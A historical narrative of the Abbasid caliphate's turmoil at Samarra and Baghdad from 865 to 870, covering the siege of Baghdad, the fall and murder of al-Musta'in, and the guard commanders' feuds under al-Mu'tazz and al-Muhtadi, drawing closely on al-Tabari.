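The next killing grew out of a dispute over an estate. Baghir, one of the men who had killed al-Mutawakkil, had been rewarded with higher pay and several estates. These included land near Kufa that a local landowner managed for 2,000 dinars a year. Ibn Marimma attacked one of Baghir's agents there and was imprisoned in chains. He escaped to Samarra and took shelter with a friend, Dulayl b. Ya'qub, a Christian who was Bugha al-Sharabi's secretary and managed his affairs. Dulayl stopped Baghir from punishing Ibn Marimma.

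Baghir was formally one of Bugha's officers, but he was popular with the Turks, and Bugha was afraid of him. On 29 January 865 he came to Bugha's house drunk and told him that Dulayl had to die. Bugha answered that he would not have stopped Baghir from killing Bugha's own son, but that Dulayl ran the affairs of the caliphate, and he asked Baghir to wait until he had found a replacement. Bugha then warned Dulayl to stay indoors and pretended to dismiss him.

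Baghir next won the favour of al-Musta'in, who proposed to give him the palace duties that Itakh had once held. Dulayl told Bugha that if he lost his posts, he would be killed next. Bugha accused Wasif of helping Baghir replace him, and Wasif said he had known nothing of the caliph's wishes. The two then agreed to get rid of Baghir. They spread a rumour that he was about to receive more troops, robes of honour and their own seats in the palace, because the caliph feared him.

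The rumour made Baghir suspicious in turn. He gathered some of the men who had sworn an oath to him before the murder of 861 and had them confirm it. According to al-Tabari, he told them they would kill al-Musta'in, Wasif and Bugha and make a son of al-Mu'tasim or al-Wathiq caliph, so that they would have the power that Wasif and Bugha now kept to themselves. A woman whom Baghir had divorced reported this to Bugha and to the caliph's mother. She may have been biased against him, and the men who acted on her story already wanted him out of the way. But Baghir had already carried out such a plot in 861. If the new plot was real, Wasif and Bugha did much to cause it, since Baghir's quarrel was with a secretary until they began to work against him.

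Al-Musta'in sent for Wasif and Bugha and accused them of wanting to kill him too. He said he had never asked them to make him caliph. They swore that they knew of no plot, and the next day they lured Baghir to Bugha's house and chained him in a bath-house. When the Turks in the northern quarters heard of it, they seized the horses in the government stables and rode armed to the Jawsaq palace. Wasif and Bugha then had Wasif's nephew and a group of men kill Baghir with axes. Wasif planned to throw Baghir's head to the rioters if they did not disperse.

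News of Baghir's death did not calm the soldiers, who had wanted him released. Wasif armed some of the Maghariba against them, and other Turkish officers shouted "no, no" at them in Turkish, but the riot ended only when they heard that the caliph, al-Musta'in, had left by boat for Baghdad with Wasif and Bugha. One witness said that the soldiers went home crestfallen. Later they looted Dulayl's house and those of his neighbours, and flogged a boatman who had hired out his boat for the journey.

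If al-Tabari's dates are right, about a week passed between the bath and the flight. A poet of the time asked why everyone should suffer a war because of Ibn Marimma. Ibn Marimma died in Baghdad soon afterwards from the sores his chains had left.

### The failed reconciliation

Al-Musta'in reached Baghdad on 5 or 6 February 865 and moved into the palace of its governor, Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir. Most of the secretaries followed him, and so did a delegation of Turkish commanders who wanted him back in Samarra, including Kalbatikin, one of Wasif's men, and Bayakbak, one of Bugha's. The commanders threw themselves down before the caliph with their belts round their necks as a sign of submission.

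Al-Musta'in reminded them that he had put about two thousand of their sons on the army's payroll, counted some four thousand of their daughters as married women, and given them gold and silver that he denied himself. They admitted their fault, and he said he forgave them. Bayakbak said that if so, the caliph should get on his horse and come with them to Samarra. At a sign from the governor, an officer nudged Bayakbak, and the governor asked whether this was a way to speak to the Commander of the Faithful. *Al-Muntasir and Three Following Caliphs*, an older narrative, describes the nudge as a blow. Al-Musta'in laughed and said that these were foreigners who knew nothing of manners. He told them to go home, assured them that their pay was safe, and said he would stay in Baghdad while he thought about where to live.

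The delegation went back angry and gave the other Turks a distorted version of his answer. Bad manners on both sides made things worse, but I doubt politeness would have saved the agreement.

With al-Musta'in in Baghdad, protected by the governor's troops, the soldiers in Samarra would have had no way to make him keep his promise about their pay.

They therefore released al-Mu'tazz from the small room in the Jawsaq palace where he and his brother al-Mu'ayyad were prisoners, and swore allegiance to him. They may have feared revenge from al-Mutawakkil's sons less than in 862, because Baghir was dead and Bugha and Wasif, who bore the most blame, were on the other side. Al-Mu'tazz ordered ten months' pay for the troops, but his officials could find only enough money for two.

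The new oath named al-Mu'ayyad as heir and carried the usual penalties of divorce and forfeiture for anyone who broke it. An elderly son of Harun al-Rashid refused to take it because al-Mu'tazz had publicly given up his claim. Al-Mu'tazz said he had done so in fear of the sword. The prince replied that nobody had told him and the others this at the time, and that they had since sworn to al-Musta'in and would lose their wives and property if they broke that oath. Al-Mu'tazz let him go home.

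### Members of the guard on both sides

Each side now had a caliph, part of the guard and allies from outside it.

| | For al-Musta'in, in Baghdad | For al-Mu'tazz, in Samarra |
|---|---|---|
| Chief commander | Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir | Abu Ahmad, brother of al-Mu'tazz |
| Commanders of the guard | Wasif, Bugha al-Sharabi | Kalbatikin, Bayakbak |
| Other forces | The governor's troops, Abna', many Shakiriyya, some Ushrusaniyya, Bedouin, armed townspeople | Maghariba, Faraghina |

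The war split the old factions. Kalbatikin and Bayakbak had belonged to Wasif and Bugha, but within weeks they held high commands in the army that besieged the two men. As that army approached, a group of Bugha's own Turks slipped out of Baghdad by night to join it. Bugha's son 'Abdallah arrived from Samarra and declared that he had come to die under his father's stirrup. After a few days he fled back to Samarra, where he told al-Mu'tazz that he had only gone to spy.

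Both caliphs wrote to Musa b. Bugha, who was in Syria with an army. Al-Tabari says at one point that Musa joined al-Mu'tazz, but elsewhere reports a letter in which Musa claimed that when he ordered his men to Baghdad, the Shakiriyya and Abna' supported him and the Turks fought him. Musa may have tried one side and then the other. Another officer, Muzahim b. Khaqan, brought about a thousand Khurasanis, Turks and Maghariba into Baghdad in April, riding between Wasif and Bugha. In August al-Mu'tazz sent him a letter inviting him to change sides, which he read to his troops. The Turks, Faraghina and Maghariba agreed, the Shakiriyya refused, and he left with about four hundred men.

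So a commander who left Samarra could not count on his faction following him. Wasif and Bugha still had titles and some followers, but they rode beside the Tahirid governor, who ran the war.

Abu Ahmad took command on 24 February with 5,000 Turks and Faraghina and 2,000 Maghariba. *Al-Muntasir and Three Following Caliphs* gives him more than 50,000 men, which is hard to believe. In May a man who reached Baghdad reported 7,000 besiegers on the east bank of the Tigris and 12,000 on the west, and said that only six commanders remained in Samarra. Al-Tabari gives no total for the defenders. The largest single force he mentions is an expedition that the governor promised to enlarge to 10,000 men.

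Reports of individual deaths are less reliable. One of the governor's generals, Abu al-Saj, was credited with killing Bayakbak in August and received 10,000 dinars after the battle, but Bayakbak helped lead a coup four years later.

### The siege of Baghdad

The governor began by stopping food shipments to Samarra. He enclosed both halves of Baghdad with walls and trenches, finishing the walls on 22 February. The work cost 330,000 dinars, including shelters for the cavalry. He placed stone-throwing engines at the gates. To block the western approach, his men broke bridges and flooded the country around al-Anbar, on the Euphrates.

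He also armed civilians. He enlisted pilgrims from Khurasan passing through on their way to Mecca, and recruited the *'ayyarun*, whom Saliba translates as vagabonds, under a leader named Yantawayh. They received shields of tarred matting and bags of stones, and from April they also received clubs studded with iron nails. Clerks entered their names on the army's rolls. Al-Tabari heard of a boy with a sling who kept hitting Turkish horsemen in the face and swam the river to escape when they charged him.

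On 14 March the governor rode out with Wasif, Bugha and a group of judges and offered to make al-Mu'tazz heir to al-Musta'in, but the besiegers did not accept. A week later they attacked on the west bank with about 4,000 men, and the defenders routed them. Al-Tabari reports 2,000 dead, a figure that presumably comes from the winning side. The governor paid fifty dirhams for each Turkish or Maghribi head. His advisers urged him to pursue the survivors, but he refused, apparently because he thought the city was safe.

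It was probably his best chance. In the summer he twice sent al-Husayn b. Isma'il to recover al-Anbar, and the Turks beat him both times. The second time, messengers who came to warn al-Husayn of the attack were told that he was asleep, then in the privy, then asleep again. In September the besiegers broke through the western wall, burned shops and raised their flags over them. Bugha and others then drove the besiegers out.

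The people outside Baghdad's walls suffered first. Abu Ahmad's troops looted the villages north of the city, and the inhabitants fled and left their harvest behind. At al-Anbar the Turks promised the townspeople safety and told them to open their shops. A day later, boats arrived with flour and oil, and the soldiers took the cargo and everything else they could find. Baghdad's governor also had houses, shops, gardens and palm trees outside the north-eastern wall cleared to make room for the fighting.

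Inside, a defender meant to shout "Victory to al-Musta'in" but shouted al-Mu'tazz's name instead. His comrades took him for an enemy and killed him, and the governor displayed his head. His mother and brother came with the body on a stretcher and screamed for the head, but did not get it. In Samarra, too, people wept when they saw prisoners from Baghdad arrive. Al-Mu'tazz feared losing their sympathy, so he gave each prisoner two dinars to stop fighting and had the heads of the dead buried.

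In the last large battle, late in the year, the defenders came out of every gate and chased the besiegers back to their camp. Whenever someone brought in a head, Wasif and Bugha said, "By God, the mawlas are broken", using the word for the guard they themselves belonged to. The Turks on their own side were visibly unhappy that heads were being collected. Then a servant on the Baghdad side forgot to lower a captured red standard, and the defenders mistook the flags behind it for a Turkish counter-attack and ran. The besieging Turks were retreating at the same moment and did not notice.

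### The governor changes sides

Muhammad b. 'Abdallah had been writing to al-Mu'tazz about peace even before this battle. When al-Mu'tazz reproached him for fighting it, Muhammad promised not to displease him again. The gates stayed shut and food prices rose. On 24 November a crowd gathered opposite Muhammad's palace and cried out that they were hungry. He told five of their elders that he was ill but would pay the soldiers and lead them out to fight. In mid-December soldiers seeking their pay and townspeople protesting the price of food gathered and demanded that he either fight or let them be. Two days later a crowd stormed the women's prison.

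While making these promises, he was exchanging envoys with Abu Ahmad, who sent him five boatloads of flour, grain and fodder. By 27 December people in Baghdad had learned that he had sworn allegiance to al-Mu'tazz.

Al-Tabari's informants disagreed about when and why the governor turned against al-Musta'in. When someone suggested to the official Sa'id b. Humayd that the governor had been a traitor from the start, Sa'id thought instead that he had begun to negotiate seriously only after his defeats at al-Anbar and at al-Mada'in, south of Baghdad. The tutor of the governor's sons blamed 'Ubaydallah b. Yahya, al-Mutawakkil's former vizier, who had promoted al-Mu'tazz in 861, for telling the governor that al-Musta'in had ordered Wasif and Bugha to kill him. Sa'id's explanation fits the course of the war better, though 'Ubaydallah's story may have given the governor, who was already losing, a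 respectable reason to stop fighting.

At first many people thought that al-Musta'in had agreed to make al-Mu'tazz his heir. When they realised that the governor meant to depose him, they surrounded the palace, tried to burn its gate and spent the night cursing the governor. Al-Musta'in had to appear on the roof in the Prophet's cloak to assure them that he was safe. The poorer townspeople had suffered most from the siege, but many supported him for longer than his commanders did. They had heard what the Turks had done in al-Mada'in and the villages, and they expected the same if the gates opened.

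### Al-Musta'in's abdication and death

In early January 866 al-Musta'in moved to another house in the city. On 7 January the governor met Abu Ahmad outside the north-eastern gate, and they discussed terms. Bugha would govern Mecca, Medina and the surrounding region, and Wasif would govern the Jabal. The governor and the Baghdad army would get a third of the revenue, and the Turks and the rest of the guard would get two thirds. Wasif and Bugha both died before al-Mu'tazz's reign ended.

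The next day al-Musta'in refused to abdicate because he believed Wasif and Bugha were still with him. When he learned that they were not, he offered his neck to the sword. Wasif, Bugha and the governor then argued with him together. Wasif said al-Musta'in had started the war by ordering him and Bugha to kill Baghir, and had also called the governor unreliable. The governor said al-Musta'in had told him nothing would go right until they were rid of Wasif and Bugha. If both were telling the truth, the caliph had tried to turn his protectors against one another, and they had now found out.

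Al-Musta'in gave in. Abu Ahmad promised him an estate and a home in Medina, but he could travel only between Medina and Mecca. Al-Musta'in insisted that al-Mu'tazz write out the terms in his own hand. When the governor offered to read him the final guarantee, al-Musta'in told him not to bother, saying that the others knew God no better than the governor did, and the governor had given him guarantees first. On 25 January preachers in Baghdad's two main mosques prayed for al-Mu'tazz as caliph. Two days later more than two hundred boats arrived with goods and sheep.

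Al-Mu'tazz did not let al-Musta'in go to Mecca, so al-Musta'in chose Basra. When someone warned him that Basra was full of plague, he asked whether that was worse than abdication. An escort of four hundred men took him only as far as Wasit, on the lower Tigris. In October 866 al-Mu'tazz had him killed.

According to *Al-Muntasir and Three Following Caliphs*, which here follows the later historian Ibn al-Athir, the officer Ahmad b. Tulun delivered al-Musta'in to his murderer. Other sources are less clear about the part played by Ahmad, who later founded a dynasty in Egypt. When the killer brought the head, al-Mu'tazz was playing chess and told him to put it aside until the game was over. Al-Mu'tazz then checked that the head was his cousin's and paid the killer five hundred pieces.

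## How two caliphs tried to set the commanders against each other

Al-Mu'tazz owed his throne to the guard that had killed his father. He could not dismiss the guard, so he tried helping one commander destroy another. Al-Muhtadi, who succeeded him in 869, had less money and a better reputation, but he eventually tried the same thing. Between them they had three leading commanders killed, and the guard overthrew both caliphs.

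### Al-Mu'tazz against Bugha al-Sharabi

Al-Mu'tazz began by weakening his own family. In 866 he removed his brother al-Mu'ayyad from the succession and imprisoned him, and al-Mu'ayyad died soon after. Al-Mu'ayyad's full brother, Abu Ahmad, had commanded the siege of Baghdad and was the only Abbasid prince who had led the guard in war. The tenth-century chronicler Eutychius, in Roger Pearse's translation of *The Annals of Eutychius of Alexandria* (2017), writes that Abu Ahmad came to hate al-Mu'tazz for what had happened to al-Mu'ayyad. The caliph banished Abu Ahmad to Wasit and then to Basra, and later let him live in Baghdad.

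Al-Mu'tazz favoured the Maghariba as a balance to the Turks. In the summer of 866 the Maghariba drove the Turks out of the Jawsaq palace, complaining that they kept killing caliphs and viziers. After a truce, Bayakbak tracked down the two Maghariba leaders and killed them. Al-Mu'tazz wanted to execute the man who had betrayed them, but had to settle for exiling him.

Rioting soldiers killed Wasif in 867, and his duties passed to Bugha al-Sharabi. Al-Mu'tazz was clearly responsible only for Bugha's later death, although Eutychius says he killed both men. By 868 the caliph and Bugha were competing for the support of Wasif's son Salih, who had kept his father's followers together. Bugha married his daughter to Salih that November. Al-Mu'tazz also courted Bayakbak, who had served in Bugha's bodyguard and broke with him that year.

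Soon after the wedding Bugha fled Samarra. He came back in secret, hoping his new son-in-law would shelter him, but guards caught him on the way. One of the Maghariba killed him on the caliph's orders, and others burned the body. Al-Mu'tazz displayed the head in Samarra and then in Baghdad, where the governor hunted down Bugha's sons.

This was the strategy's one clear success, but it mostly helped Salih. With Wasif and Bugha dead and Musa b. Bugha away in Iran, nobody in Samarra could match Salih and Bayakbak. In May 869 Salih seized the caliph's chief secretaries. In July he, Bayakbak and Musa's brother Muhammad b. Bugha deposed al-Mu'tazz, who could not pay the troops.

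Al-Mu'tazz may have had one last chance to divide them. *The Revolt of the Zanj* (1992), David Waines's translation of part of al-Tabari's history, includes a report that the angry Turks offered to kill Salih and calm down if the caliph gave them 50,000 dinars. He asked his mother, Qabiha, for the money, but she said she had none at hand. After al-Mu'tazz died, Salih's agents broke through a wall and found about a million dinars in a hidden chamber of hers, along with baskets of emeralds, large beads and rubies. Salih remarked that she had let her son die for a miserable 50,000 dinars, but this proves little because he had good reason to blame her. The offer is believable, because unpaid soldiers had little reason to protect a commander.

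### What happened to Baghdad

In 865, Baghdad's Tahirid governor kept a rival caliph on the throne for almost a year. A caliph in trouble with his own guard needed such an ally, but al-Mu'tazz neglected this one. When the governor asked for an advance to pay the city's guards, the Turks prompted the caliph to reply that if the governor needed the guards for himself, he could pay them himself, and that if they were for the caliph, the caliph did not care about them, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Al-Mu'tazz*. The guards rebelled, and the governor set fire to a bridge and the bazaar beside it to hold them off.

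The governor, Muhammad b. 'Abdallah, died in November 867 and left his duties to his brother 'Ubaydallah. Part of the family preferred Muhammad's son, and the two sides fought in the streets. In March 869 al-Mu'tazz appointed a third brother, Sulayman, as governor. Before leaving office, 'Ubaydallah emptied the treasury of the family estates and collected taxes on crops that were not yet ripe. Sulayman arrived with an army from Khurasan and found nothing to pay it with. The caliph assigned him revenue from the countryside as a loan to pay Baghdad's own troops, not the newcomers, but Sulayman never received it.

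Baghdad therefore did little for al-Mu'tazz when he fell. Preachers in the two main mosques still prayed for him the following Friday. The next morning soldiers attacked Sulayman's palace, but they were shouting for Abu Ahmad. An officer named Yarjukh brought 30,000 dinars from Samarra for their pay and withdrew when they rushed out to meet him. After more negotiation he sent them money, which satisfied them. Baghdad swore allegiance to the new caliph on 21 July, about a week after Samarra.

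A strong Tahirid governor would at least have given al-Mu'tazz somewhere to run, but might not have saved him. Muhammad had abandoned al-Musta'in when the war went badly, and he might have abandoned al-Mu'tazz too.

### Al-Muhtadi's piety

The new caliph was the same Muhammad, son of al-Wathiq, whom the council of 847 had rejected as too small for the robe. He was now in his late thirties and took the title al-Muhtadi. He refused to let anyone swear allegiance to him until al-Mu'tazz had come before him and given up the office.

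He made a show of living simply. He sent the singers away from Samarra and had the palace lions killed, the dogs turned out and the musical instruments destroyed. He told the soldiers that since his accession he had taken only 15,000 dinars for himself, his family and his servants, while al-Mu'tazz's mother had needed ten million a year. He also revived the *mazalim*, a court of appeal in which the ruler could hear complaints against anyone, and heard ordinary people's cases himself.

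This won him support independent of the commanders. When some of them discussed deposing him in January 870, Bayakbak's brother objected that the caliph was a good Muslim who fasted and did not drink. The brother said he would go to Khurasan and tell everyone if they killed him. Leaflets appeared in the main mosque and the streets, asking Muslims to pray for a caliph as just as 'Umar b. al-Khattab, the second successor of the Prophet. In a petition that same month, the rank and file threatened to kill the commanders if anyone touched a hair of the caliph's head.

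But al-Muhtadi's reputation gave him no way to enforce his orders. In September 869 Salih had two of al-Mu'tazz's secretaries publicly flogged with five hundred lashes each, and both died. Al-Muhtadi asked whether prison would not have been enough. He had disapproved of their torture for weeks without stopping it.

### Salih's fall

Musa b. Bugha was at al-Rayy, near modern Tehran, fighting a rebellion in northern Iran. Before al-Mu'tazz fell, his mother Qabiha had written to Musa asking for help. The news of al-Mu'tazz's death made Musa less eager to come, but his soldiers pressed him to take them to Samarra. They had heard how much money Salih was extracting there and resented that other troops were enjoying it. Before leaving, Musa collected the next year's land tax. The people of al-Rayy protested that they had not yet begun to farm for that year, but he ignored them.

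Al-Muhtadi sent Musa letters telling him to stay at his post, followed by two envoys from the caliph's own clan. If he had wanted to play Musa and Salih off against each other, he should have welcomed Musa. Salih kept telling the caliph that Musa was a rebel. Musa replied to the caliph that he would not be safe from his own troops if he tried to turn them back. That may have been an excuse, but his soldiers did nearly attack the envoys.

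Musa entered Samarra on 19 December 869 while al-Muhtadi was hearing appeals. The caliph kept him waiting, and the discussion that followed dragged on until the Turks began muttering in their own language. They suspected al-Muhtadi was stalling so that Salih could surprise them. They put the caliph on a horse and took him to another commander's palace. Musa swore on the grave of al-Mutawakkil that he meant no harm. A man who overheard him thought he should have chosen the grave of a caliph who had died naturally, as witnesses had named Musa among al-Mutawakkil's killers.

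The next day al-Muhtadi promised not to side with Salih, and the soldiers renewed their oath to the caliph. Salih had counted about five thousand men that morning, but by evening he had eight hundred, most of them his own freedmen. He got up without a word and disappeared.

On 4 January al-Muhtadi produced a letter in Salih's handwriting, which he said an unknown woman had delivered. In it Salih explained where the seized money had gone and said he was hiding in Samarra to avoid a battle. The caliph urged everyone to make peace. The commanders concluded that he knew where Salih was, and the next day they met to discuss deposing him. Al-Muhtadi came out to them wearing a sword and said he was ready to die. But he also said that Salih was only a soldier like them, and that they could hunt Salih down if they wished.

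The caliph had already made matters worse by remarking that Bayakbak must have profited from Salih's seizures, and that Muhammad b. Bugha had taken part too. Both accusations were probably true. They could have divided the two men from Musa, who had been in Iran during the seizures, but instead they made both men furious with the caliph.

A compromise of 13 January would have given Salih safe conduct and restored him to his father's rank. The next day Salih's relatives and followers rode out armed, and Musa responded with about four thousand horsemen. He threatened to remove from the payroll any supporter of Salih who did not report to the palace, and to destroy his house.

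A slave boy eventually gave Salih away. He had gone into a house for a drink of water and heard someone warn "the commander" in Persian to hide. He told a man he knew, who came with three others, found Salih combing his beard, and captured him bareheaded and barefoot. The man said he would release Salih if they met two of Salih's friends on the way, but everyone they met wanted to help abuse him. As an escort took him towards the caliph's palace, a soldier serving under Musa's lieutenant, Muflih, struck him from behind, and his head was cut off. Al-Mas'udi instead reports that Salih either died fighting or burned to death in an oven.

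When Salih's head was brought to al-Muhtadi, he told them to cover it and went on with his prayers. On 29 January Musa's men carried it through Samarra, proclaiming that this was the punishment for killing one's master. Bayakbak, who had helped Salih depose that master, the caliph al-Mu'tazz, refused congratulations and said that Salih had been his brother.

Al-Muhtadi had not planned Salih's death and gained nothing from it. It left Musa without an equal in Samarra, and al-Muhtadi later told Muhammad b. Bugha that Salih had been more useful to him than Musa.

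### The letter to Bayakbak

In April Musa and Bayakbak marched north against the rebel Musawir, who belonged to the Kharijites, a sect that rejected the Abbasid caliphs. At the beginning of June soldiers came to the palace in Samarra to demand their pay and the removal of their commanders. Musa's brother Muhammad fled, and al-Muhtadi sent him four letters promising him safety. When Muhammad returned, the caliph asked him where all the money had gone. Soldiers seized him, and the caliph imprisoned him. His captors made him hand over between 15,000 and 20,000 dinars, then killed him and threw his body into an underground canal.

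With Musa still in the field, al-Muhtadi tried to take the army from him. In al-Tabari's first account, the caliph wrote to Bayakbak, ordering him to take over command and either kill Musa and Muflih or bring them back in chains. Bayakbak took the letter straight to Musa. He said it looked like a plot against all of them, and that if the caliph did this to Musa today, he could do it to Bayakbak tomorrow. Musa told him to go to Samarra and pretend to be on the caliph's side, and then they could plan to kill him.

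When Bayakbak went, al-Muhtadi demanded to know why he had left the army without carrying out the order. Bayakbak replied that Musa and Muflih had been too strong for him. The caliph disarmed him and would not let him go home, and Bayakbak's men surrounded the palace. Salih b. 'Ali, a relative of the caliph, reminded al-Muhtadi that his ancestor al-Mansur had killed Abu Muslim, a general who had grown too powerful, and that Abu Muslim's followers had quietened down as soon as they saw his head. Al-Muhtadi had a former blacksmith kill Bayakbak. When an officer threw the head to the crowd, the Turks killed the officer.

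Al-Tabari's other informants disagree about Bayakbak's intentions:

- In one account he came as an obedient subject, and a soldier of the guard told the caliph that he had promised Musa to murder him.
- In another he and Musa read the letter and agreed to return to Samarra together, with no mention of a murder plot.
- An eyewitness does not mention a letter to Bayakbak at all. In his account the caliph's supporters wrote to the army's officers, asking them to replace Musa and Muflih and bring them in by force if they resisted. About a thousand men deserted Musa. Bayakbak left him the same night and gave himself up at the palace the next morning with several other commanders.

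Two of the accounts agree that Bayakbak showed Musa the letter, and he probably did. The evidence for the private conversation about killing the caliph is weaker. Bayakbak was dead within days, so the story most likely came from Musa's side, which needed to justify what followed. An assassin would also have had little obvious reason to walk into the palace and give up his sword. Perhaps Bayakbak had not decided whom to support and wanted to see what the caliph would offer. If so, al-Muhtadi killed the one senior commander who might have helped him against Musa.

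### The battle and the caliph's death

Most accounts date the decisive battle to Sunday 17 June. According to the eyewitness, Bayakbak's death caused no unrest overnight, but on Sunday morning the Turks complained that the caliph was treating the Faraghina as their equals in the palace. They had decided that he was killing their leaders so that the Faraghina and the Maghariba could gain the upper hand. They walked out and joined Bayakbak's troops and the soldiers of al-Karkh.

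Al-Muhtadi asked the Faraghina whether they could handle the Turks, and said he would back down before the confrontation if they doubted it. They assured him that they could, with the help of the Maghariba. He marched out with about six thousand men against ten thousand. Fewer than a thousand of his men were Turks, made up of Yarjukh's contingent and Salih b. Wasif's former troops. As the two sides closed in, Yarjukh's men broke away and Salih's old soldiers fled home. The first account says explicitly that the Turks on the caliph's side went over to Bayakbak's brother. The eyewitness's report that Yarjukh later led the party that captured the caliph supports this. A brother of Musa counted 780 dead, while others put the losses in the previous day's fighting alone at between one and four thousand.

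Al-Muhtadi rode through Samarra with his sword drawn, calling on people to defend their caliph. Only a group of *'ayyarun* followed him, street fighters of the kind who had defended Baghdad in 865. They seized his bridle, made him open the prison, and then left him. In another version he chose to open the prison, hoping that the prisoners would fight for him, but they ran away. The Turks wounded him with an arrow and then caught him on a rooftop.

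Al-Muhtadi refused to abdicate. His captors argued that he had promised in writing not to deceive or kill any of the commanders, and had agreed that they could depose him if he broke that promise. He died on 20 or 21 June. Several informants say that the Turks crushed his testicles, and one says that they cut off his fingers and toes. The men who formally viewed the body reported only the arrow wound and a sword cut from the battle. If they were honest, his fingers and toes had not been cut off. But he could still have been killed in a way that left few marks, which would have suited the Turks because they wanted witnesses to find nothing suspicious.

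### When the guard closed ranks

Killing a single commander did not usually unite the others. Nobody revolted over the killing of Bugha al-Sharabi in 868, although Muflih wept over his head more than a year later and swore to avenge him. Most of the men who rode with Musa against Salih in January 870 reportedly sympathised with Salih. In both cases, other commanders wanted the victim gone and had troops of their own.

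June 870 was different because al-Muhtadi threatened several commanders at once. He had killed Muhammad b. Bugha after promising him safety, and he had tried to have Musa and Muflih arrested. When he then killed Bayakbak, no commander could feel safe in obeying him. But fear among the commanders does not fully explain the battle. Musa took no part in it, because he had gone off towards the Khurasan Road with one or two thousand men and reached Samarra only on 23 June, after the caliph was dead. Most of the men who fought al-Muhtadi were ordinary Turks, and some of them had come to the palace two weeks earlier to complain about their commanders. He lost their support when he seemed to favour other corps over the Turks as a whole.

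He had little to offer them instead. He paid Turks who swore loyalty two dirhams a day and fed them barley meal. After his capture he admitted, while being beaten, that he had 600,000 dinars on deposit in Baghdad. If that was true, he had kept back money that might have saved him, but he may have named whatever sum his captors wanted to hear. He also had no officers of his own. According to one informant, he gave command of his army to a son of Wasif and a son of Bugha al-Sharabi.

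Soldiers of the guard seized Muhammad b. Bugha in front of al-Muhtadi and called him the caliph's enemy. After the caliph's defeat, they recovered Muhammad's body, and the Turks broke a thousand swords over his grave, as was their custom when a chief died.

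## The soldiers' mutiny of 870 and the settlement that followed

Many of the Turks who mourned Muhammad b. Bugha in June 870 had probably wanted him out of office a few weeks earlier. The rank and file had begun to organise against their commanders in January, during the hunt for Salih b. Wasif. Al-Tabari reports what they asked the caliph for and copies out the caliph's replies. This account is probably the best evidence of what the ordinary soldiers of the guard wanted.

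### Three days of petitions

On Wednesday 11 January soldiers in al-Karkh and al-Dur, the northern quarters, sent a spokesman to al-Muhtadi to ask if they could talk to one of his brothers. He sent the eldest, Abu al-Qasim 'Abdallah. The soldiers told 'Abdallah that they were loyal to the caliph and had heard that Musa b. Bugha, Bayakbak and others wanted to depose him. They also complained that their pay was late and that the commanders' land grants had damaged the estates and the land tax. Most of the remaining tax, they said, went to their chiefs as bonuses and supplements, or to women and other people who did not belong on the army's payroll.

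Both complaints were about commanders enriching themselves with money meant to pay their own men. Land grants let them take revenue before it reached the treasury, and false names on the payroll let them take it afterwards.

Abu al-Qasim told them to put all this in a letter. The next morning he brought an answer in the caliph's own handwriting, and the soldiers' secretary read it out to about 150 horsemen and 500 foot soldiers. Al-Muhtadi said that he would look into the land grants and bonuses. The soldiers replied with a formal petition, in which they asked:

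- that the caliph decide all questions of rank, high and low, without interference from anyone
- that the army return to its organisation under al-Musta'in, with a chief over every nine men, a deputy over every fifty and a commander over every hundred
- that the clerks strike the women, supplements and bonuses from the registers
- that members of the guard stay out of tax contracts, under which a contractor promised the treasury a fixed sum and kept whatever he collected above it (the wording of this demand is uncertain)
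- that pay arrive every two months
- that the caliph stop making land grants
- that he be free to promote anyone he liked and to raise anyone's pay.

The soldiers wanted to return to the organisation used under al-Musta'in, who had lost his throne only four years before. Some of them had probably helped to besiege him in Baghdad. The appeal of his system is still easy to see, since an officer with a hundred men could not depose a caliph or empty a treasury. But Wasif and Bugha al-Sharabi had dominated the government under it, so it could hardly have been enough to restrain the great commanders.

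When the petition arrived, al-Muhtadi was about to hear legal appeals, and the commanders were standing before him in order of rank. He withdrew with Musa b. Bugha, then told his vizier, Sulayman b. Wahb, who had once been Musa's secretary, to approve the requests. Sulayman wrote a reply of a paragraph or two, but Abu al-Qasim warned that the soldiers would accept only the caliph's own handwriting. Al-Muhtadi crossed out Sulayman's reply and approved the demands himself, one at a time.

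Abu al-Qasim was back with this document by noon on Thursday, and his audience had grown to about four thousand. Envoys from Musa, Bayakbak and Muhammad b. Bugha came with him to offer their masters' excuses. The soldiers now had everything they had asked for, at least on paper, but after a long discussion they wrote another letter with different demands.

In their second letter, the soldiers were milder about land grants, asking only that they return to their former terms, but they went further in other ways. They asked the caliph to give the army to one of his brothers or to another suitable man from outside the guard. They wanted Salih and Musa to answer for the wealth each had acquired, and gatekeepers from the guard to lose their elite status and rank with the ordinary palace troops. They also asked for the return of properties that small owners had signed over to powerful men in exchange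 for protection. In a separate letter, they told the commanders not to meddle with the caliph's decisions.

Al-Muhtadi agreed again and promised to choose a brother or another suitable person. Musa and his colleagues wrote that the soldiers were their brothers and cousins and that they would support the soldiers' requests. Musa had stationed five hundred horsemen at the gate between the palace and al-Karkh. Abu al-Qasim finished reading everything out in the evening, and the soldiers said they would give him their decision in the morning.

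### How the soldiers fell out

On Friday he waited until late afternoon but got no decision. One group would be satisfied if the caliph paid them in full. Another wanted three of the caliph's brothers to take command, one each in al-Karkh, al-Dur and Samarra, and refused to serve under anyone from the guard. The smallest group wanted Salih back. He had promised the troops six months' pay before he disappeared, so this group too may have been thinking mainly of money.

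Al-Muhtadi then sent his brother out again with Muhammad b. Bugha. According to al-Tabari, the caliph had just transferred the army to Muhammad, which was almost the opposite of what the second letter had asked for. After more argument, the crowd settled on a third list. Under it, Musa would hold the rank of his father, Bugha the Elder, Salih would hold Wasif's, and Bayakbak would regain his old rank. The army would stay under its present command until Salih came out of hiding, and the men would receive their pay.

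The soldiers had been protesting against the commanders' power, but in a little over a day they were requesting which commanders should have it. They agreed on this request, then began to quarrel about it again after walking about 150 cubits, less than a hundred yards.

The next day, Musa's cavalry rode out against Salih's armed followers, and men who had gathered on the open ground near the palace ran for the alleys without waiting for one another.

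The soldiers had shown that they could agree on what was wrong, but the commanders could simply wait them out. The soldiers had a spokesman and a secretary, but apparently no leader who could accept an offer in their name and hold them to it. Their demands were also easy to separate, since a man who mainly wanted his back pay had no reason to hold out for a change of command once somebody promised it.

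The rank and file tried again at the beginning of June, when Musa and Bayakbak were away fighting the Kharijite rebel Musawir. In the fullest account, about four thousand of them filled the palace and this time refused to deal with go-betweens. They wanted the caliph's brothers to replace their commanders, and they accused the commanders and secretaries of having taken 150 million coins from the treasury, with no mention of whether these were gold or silver. They were warned that it would be hard to take power and money from such men, and told to consider whether they had the patience to see it through, but they insisted on their demands. About a thousand swore an oath that day to keep their word and protect the caliph.

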